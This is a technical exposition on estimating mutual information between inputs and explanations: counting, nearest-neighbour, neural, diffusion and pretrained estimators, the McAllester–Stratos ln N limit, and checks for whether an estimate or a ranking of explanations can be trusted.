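If a network contains noise or has discrete units, a layer's position in the information plane shows how much information the layer carries, but not what that information is about. Suppose every image of a digit has a watermark that identifies the digit. One network uses the shape and another uses the watermark, and both reduce each image to one of ten states. Their final hidden layers occupy the same point in the plane, although only the first network would work on images without watermarks.

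Scrambling a layer with a reversible code also leaves its position unchanged. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby considered this an advantage because it lets them compare networks whose individual units do different things. They also suggested that interpreting single units can be meaningless. But two layers at the same point can differ in ways that matter for interpretation, such as whether one unit responds to wheels and another to windows.

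The plane can still help diagnose a network. In one of Nothnagel and Geiger's networks, the last hidden layer ended up with nearly the same complexity as the layer before it. Since each layer is a function of the previous one, this suggests that the last layer was only relabelling its input and might be unnecessary. Penalising bits during training can also reduce the number of parts to examine. It left Murphy with one head to study, but Murphy still had to look at images and paste in copies of patches to find out what that head was signalling.

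## Estimating mutual information from samples

A researcher who studies explanations written by people has N pairs of inputs and explanations, but no formula for p(t|x). The upper bound on complexity used for networks with added noise requires that formula. Relevance is easier when there are only a few labels, because a trained decoder still gives a lower bound on I(T;Y). For complexity, and for targets with many possible values, the researcher has to estimate mutual information from the samples.

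### Counting and nearest neighbours

The oldest method sorts the values into bins and counts how often each combination occurs, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did for the layers of a network. It needs far more samples than there are combinations. Nothnagel and Geiger checked this on 1,000 random strings of binary digits. The estimated entropy fell below the true value once the strings had more than about seven digits and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits.

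With written explanations, counting can underestimate complexity and overestimate relevance at the same time. If 1,000 explanations are all different, the estimated complexity is 10 bits, even if the true value is 200 bits. Each explanation also occurs with only one label, so the estimated relevance equals H(Y), the maximum, even if the explanations are random letters.

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid fixed bins. The most widely used is KSG, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004. For each pair, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair. It then counts how many inputs lie within that distance of the pair's input (n_x), and how many explanations lie within it of the pair's explanation (n_t). The estimate is roughly the average of

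log₂ [kN / (n_x n_t)]

With 1,000 pairs and k = 5, the estimate is zero bits when both counts are about 71, and 5.6 bits when both are 10. If similar inputs have similar explanations, the counts are small because the same few pairs are close in both input and explanation.

KSG assumes that distances are meaningful and that the data are spread fairly evenly within each neighbourhood. Text must therefore be converted into a list of numbers. When the data have many dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and the estimate is usually too low.

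### Neural lower bounds

MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a network called a critic to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, in which each input has another input's explanation. If f(x,t) is the critic's score for a pair, then in nats

I(X;T) ≥ E_real[f] − ln E_shuffled[e^f]

The second average is hard to estimate because rare shuffled pairs with high scores can dominate it. Suppose one shuffled pair in a million scores 20 and all the others score 0. The true value of the second term is 6.2 nats, but 99% of samples of 10,000 shuffled pairs contain no such pair and give zero. The mutual information estimate is then 6.2 nats too high, so it is no longer a lower bound.

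InfoNCE, also from 2018, is more stable. The critic takes an input and K explanations and predicts which explanation belongs to the input. The estimate is log₂ K minus the critic's average cross-entropy in bits. Cross-entropy is never negative, so with K = 256 the estimate cannot exceed 8 bits, no matter how many pairs the researcher has collected.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) shows that estimates can be too low or too high. On data with 8 bits of mutual information, InfoNCE estimates with batches of 128 levelled off near 7 bits. SMILE, a version of MINE that limits the critic's scores, gave estimates far above 8 bits as the sample grew. The paper's remedy is an information bottleneck, in which the critic receives noisy summaries of the two variables and training penalizes the information in those summaries.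 With this penalty, SMILE estimates stayed close to 8 bits for samples of more than about 100 pairs.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) proposes a corrected version of InfoNCE. In tests on Gaussian data, digit images and text embeddings with 2 to 10 bits of mutual information, its estimates followed the true values more closely than those of the other neural estimators. The tests used batches of 64, which limit ordinary InfoNCE estimates to at most 6 bits.

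### Flows, diffusion models and pretrained estimators

A normalising flow is a network that computes a reversible transformation. Some estimators use one flow to turn the inputs into Gaussian variables and another to do the same for the explanations. Reversible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, so these estimators can calculate it from the transformed variables with a simple formula for Gaussians. The formula assumes that the two transformed variables are jointly Gaussian, but the dependence between them may be more complicated.

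*MINDE* (2023) introduced diffusion estimators, which add noise to one variable and train a network to remove it, with and without access to the other variable. The more the second variable helps, the more information the two share. The estimate sums the squared difference between the network's two predictions over all noise levels. Unlike InfoNCE, this approach has no built-in upper limit on its estimates, but the network has to learn everything about the data, including details unrelated to the dependence between the variables.

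All these networks need new training for each dataset, whereas pretrained estimators are trained once, on artificial data. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) generated 625,000 sets of pairs with known mutual information and trained a network to predict that value directly. With 300 to 500 pairs, its typical error was 0.5 nats on families of distributions used in training and 3.0 nats on new ones, compared with 5.2 and 6.6 nats for KSG. The true values ranged up to 40 nats. The larger error on new families is a concern for explanations, which resemble neither the training families nor the new ones tested.

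*ALICE* (Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi, 2026) combines pretraining with the diffusion approach. Its network takes a sample of pairs as input and, without further training, predicts how to remove noise from data of that kind.

### How the estimators compare

Franzese and colleagues tested ALICE on 40 artificial problems with known answers, in which the two variables together have between 2 and 100 dimensions. The table gives the average error in nats.

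| Estimator | 1,000 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ALICE | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| MINDE | 0.353 | 0.070 |
| InfoNCE | 0.887 | 0.123 |

With 1,000 pairs, a classical method that measures only linear correlations had the second-lowest error, 0.195. *InfoAtlas* (2026), another pretrained estimator, had an error of 0.25 to 0.28 at every sample size. ALICE had some advantage, because its training data included Gaussian and Student's t distributions, from which many of the test problems are built.

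With 10,000 pairs, ALICE's error was 0.060 nats (0.087 bits), more than twice the 0.038-bit difference in relevance between noisy A and patchy A in the two-bit film review.

The estimators rank differently on real images. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, paired images of the same class. The two images share only their class, so with ten equally common classes, their mutual information is 2.3 nats. The researchers tested the estimators on the pixels of MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs that a network had first reduced to 16 numbers each. The table shows errors in nats.

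| Estimator | Digit pixels, true value 2.3 | Reduced photographs, true value 2.3 | Reduced photographs, true value 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Too slow | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WKL (nearest neighbours) | Too slow | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MINDE, conditional version | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| MINDE, joint version | Unstable | 6.50 | 4.06 |

On the reduced photographs, the simplest method in the table was the most accurate. WKL's error equaled the true mutual information at every level tested, which suggests that its estimate was always zero. On unreduced CIFAR-10 photographs, the neural lower bounds failed completely. Reducing the data cannot increase the true mutual information, so a valid lower bound for the reduced data also holds for the originals.

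Foresti and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour estimators did best on low-dimensional data, neural lower bounds did well on data that a good network had already compressed, and diffusion estimators did best when both the dimension and the mutual information were high.

### The ln N limit

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that part of the difficulty remains whichever estimator is used. If a method guarantees with high confidence, for any distribution, that its estimate does not exceed the true mutual information, then that estimate can grow no faster than ln N, where N is the number of samples.

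Mutual information is the KL divergence of real pairs from shuffled pairs. Suppose a contaminated source produces a real pair with probability 1/N and a shuffled pair otherwise. The divergence of real pairs from this source is at most ln N, because the source gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability it has among real pairs. But at least a quarter of the time, N draws from the source contain no real pair and look just like draws of shuffled pairs. A method whose guarantee holds for the contaminated source therefore cannot give an estimate that exceeds ln N for shuffled pairs either.

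For 50,000 samples, ln N is 10.8 nats, or 15.6 bits. McAllester and Stratos proved this version of the limit for a method that knows the distribution of real pairs and needs to sample only the shuffled ones. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for methods that have samples of both, such as MINE.

A method could also use the fact that the shuffled pairs are made from the real ones. For such methods, McAllester and Stratos proved a looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 26.6 nats for 50,000 pairs. The factor of 2 comes from the birthday problem. If 50,000 explanations are all different, the number of possible explanations might be unlimited or might be only 370 billion, since 370 billion equally likely explanations would produce a repeat only about 0.3% of the time. Their entropy would be 26.6 nats, which is the most information an explanation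 could then carry.

The limit seldom matters for relevance, because naming one of 1,000 classes takes only 6.9 nats (about 10 bits). It does matter for complexity, because a paragraph of text could carry hundreds of bits about an input, and a researcher could not collect enough pairs to guarantee a lower bound that high without further assumptions.

### What the limit does not forbid

The theorem applies to guaranteed lower bounds that hold for every distribution. Estimates that lack a guarantee or rely on assumptions about the data can be higher.

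McAllester and Stratos propose training one model to predict X and another to predict X from T, then subtracting the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. Researchers can estimate each cross-entropy well from modest samples, and each is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. On Gaussian data with 106.3 nats of mutual information, this method gave 104.2, MINE gave 34.6 and InfoNCE gave 4.85, its maximum for a batch of 128. The conditions were favourable, since McAllester and Stratos tuned every method to come as close as possible to the known answer.

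If X and T are jointly Gaussian, their correlations determine the mutual information, and a moderate sample is enough to estimate those correlations. A less restrictive assumption is that X and T depend on each other through only a few hidden variables. Abdelaleem and colleagues created pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information. About 256 sampled pairs were enough for a good estimate when 10 hidden variables carried that information, but even 100,000 were not enough when it was spread over 500.

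A wrong assumption about the data can produce large errors. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the formula for linear correlations to nonlinear data, the estimate kept rising without limit as they included more correlations.

### Checking an estimate

The true mutual information is unknown for real explanations, so a researcher has to test the estimator on cases where that value, or a bound on it, is known.

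A good first test of an estimator uses artificial data with the same number of samples and dimensions as the real data. Gaussian variables are convenient because d independent pairs with correlation ρ share −(d/2) log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. For example, ten pairs with a correlation of 0.49 share about 2 bits. The researcher can then raise the correlation to see where the estimate stops matching the true value. Gaussians are the easiest case, so it's worth repeating the test after a reversible distortion of each variable, or with real images paired by class.

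Shuffling the explanations among the inputs should bring the estimate close to zero. If the result is clearly positive, the estimator is indicating dependence where there is none. The joint version of MINDE, for example, gave about 4 nats for unrelated photographs. McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure gives an idea of the size of the error. Shuffling 99 times also provides a significance test. If the real pairs score higher than every shuffle, the p-value for "no dependence" is 0.01. A near-zero estimate on shuffled pairs does not show that the estimator can measure dependence, since one that always returns zero would give the same result.

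Processing an explanation further, for example by deleting every second word, cannot add information. If the estimate rises, the estimator probably underestimated the information in the longer version. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) proposed a test of this kind, along with one for independence and one for additivity, in which two unrelated pairs of images together should give twice the information of one pair. None of the estimators in that paper passed all three tests on images. *MINDE* reports good results on all three, but MIST passed only the independence test, and did so approximately.

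Some checks on an estimate are easy to run. Mutual information is symmetric, so swapping the two variables should not change the result, but *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (2025) warns that its method can give different answers depending on which variable's entropy it starts from. Estimated relevance should never exceed H(Y), and it should not exceed the estimated complexity unless the explainer has seen the answer.

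Sample size needs its own check, because a biased estimate can look perfectly stable when the researcher repeats it on the same amount of data. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend the following steps:

1. Estimate the mutual information from all the data, then from each half, each third and so on, down to tenths.
2. Plot the estimates against the number of parts.
3. If they lie on a straight line, extend it to zero parts, which stands for unlimited data, and report that value with an interval.
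4. If the line bends, report that the estimation failed.

On noisy digit images that shared only their class, this procedure estimated the mutual information at 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, close to the true value of about 3.3. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimate was still rising at around 100,000 pairs when the whole network was trained from scratch, but it settled quickly when the network had already been trained on photographs. An estimate that keeps rising as pairs are added reflects the amount of data as well as the dependence between the variables.

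Researchers should compare estimators that fail in different ways. When mutual information is high, InfoNCE tends to underestimate it and SMILE tends to overestimate it, so a large gap between their estimates suggests that at least one is wrong. Agreement between two lower bounds is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between InfoNCE and SMILE, because both bounds may be too low for the same reason.

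### Guarantees for discrete explanations

Stronger guarantees are possible when the explanation and the target each have a small number of possible values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula for the necessary sample size. For two yes-or-no variables, the formula requires about 265,000 pairs to guarantee an error below 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. This figure is for the worst case. The paper also derives narrower intervals that use the observed frequencies.

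*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) applies such guarantees to the bottleneck. Suppose a researcher has 20 versions of an explainer, trained with different values of β, and wants the one with the lowest complexity whose relevance is at least 0.4 bits. Choosing from the estimates alone is risky because some versions will pass by luck. The method instead tests the hypothesis that the relevance is too low for each version, using a lower confidence bound on I(T;Y).

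Testing 20 versions requires a correction, because if all of them fell just short of the required relevance and each test had a 5% error rate, one would pass on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, so each version is tested at 0.25%. The chance of certifying any inadequate version is then at most 5%. This guarantee covers the relevance of the chosen version but not its complexity.

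Researchers can extend this to longer explanations by sorting them into a few groups by a rule fixed in advance. Grouping cannot increase relevance, so a lower bound for the groups also holds for the full explanations. An upper bound on the groups' complexity may not hold for the full explanations, because grouping can discard most of their information about the input.

### When a ranking is reliable

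Many studies only need to rank several explanations, and an estimator with the same error for all of them still ranks them correctly. Equal error is most plausible when the explanations have the same format and length, the sample size and training are the same, and no estimate is near an upper limit. The differences between estimates should also be clearly larger than the variation across subsets of the data.

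Franzese and colleagues slid a six-letter window along 2,994 stretches of DNA and estimated how much information its contents give about whether the stretch is a promoter, a region where a cell starts reading a gene. The estimate was near zero along most of the stretch and peaked 30 to 32 letters before the starting point, within the range of 26 to 39 letters where biologists already knew of an important pattern. Every window had the same length and every estimate used the same number of examples, so the position of the peak is credible even if its height is slightly wrong.

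Gritsai and colleagues tested rankings on artificial data in which only 2 of 32 features affected the target. MIST identified these two features more reliably than KSG or MINE, especially in small samples, even though it had failed two of the three consistency tests.

Rankings become unreliable when explanations differ in format. Foresti and colleagues tested MINDE on two datasets with a true value of 128 nats, one a reversible recoding of the other. The estimate was about 100 nats for the Gaussian version and 50 for the recoded one. An explanation with 40% less information could therefore have ranked first only because its format suited the estimator. Comparing a heatmap with a paragraph carries the same risk. *ReMem* (2025) avoids one form of this risk by comparing networks only if their last layers have the same number of features.

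A ceiling on the estimate also makes it impossible to rank explanations whose true values exceed it. With 256 items, InfoNCE gives at most 8 bits, so if two explanations carry 9 and 12 bits, any difference between their estimates is noise.

*Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses three estimators and reports the trends on which they agree. MINE and InfoNCE are lower bounds, and CLUB is an upper bound if its model of one variable given the other is accurate. Agreement among all three is therefore better evidence than agreement between the two lower bounds.

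An estimator can rank explanations correctly by relevance and by complexity but still rank them incorrectly by the bottleneck objective. The objective subtracts β times complexity from relevance, so an error in the scale of either estimate can change the ranking. Suppose one explanation has a relevance of 1 bit and a complexity of 4 bits, and another has 0.8 and 2. With β at 0.15, they score 0.4 and 0.5, so the second is better. If an estimator reports relevance correctly but halves both complexities, the scores become 0.7 and 0.65, and the first appears better.
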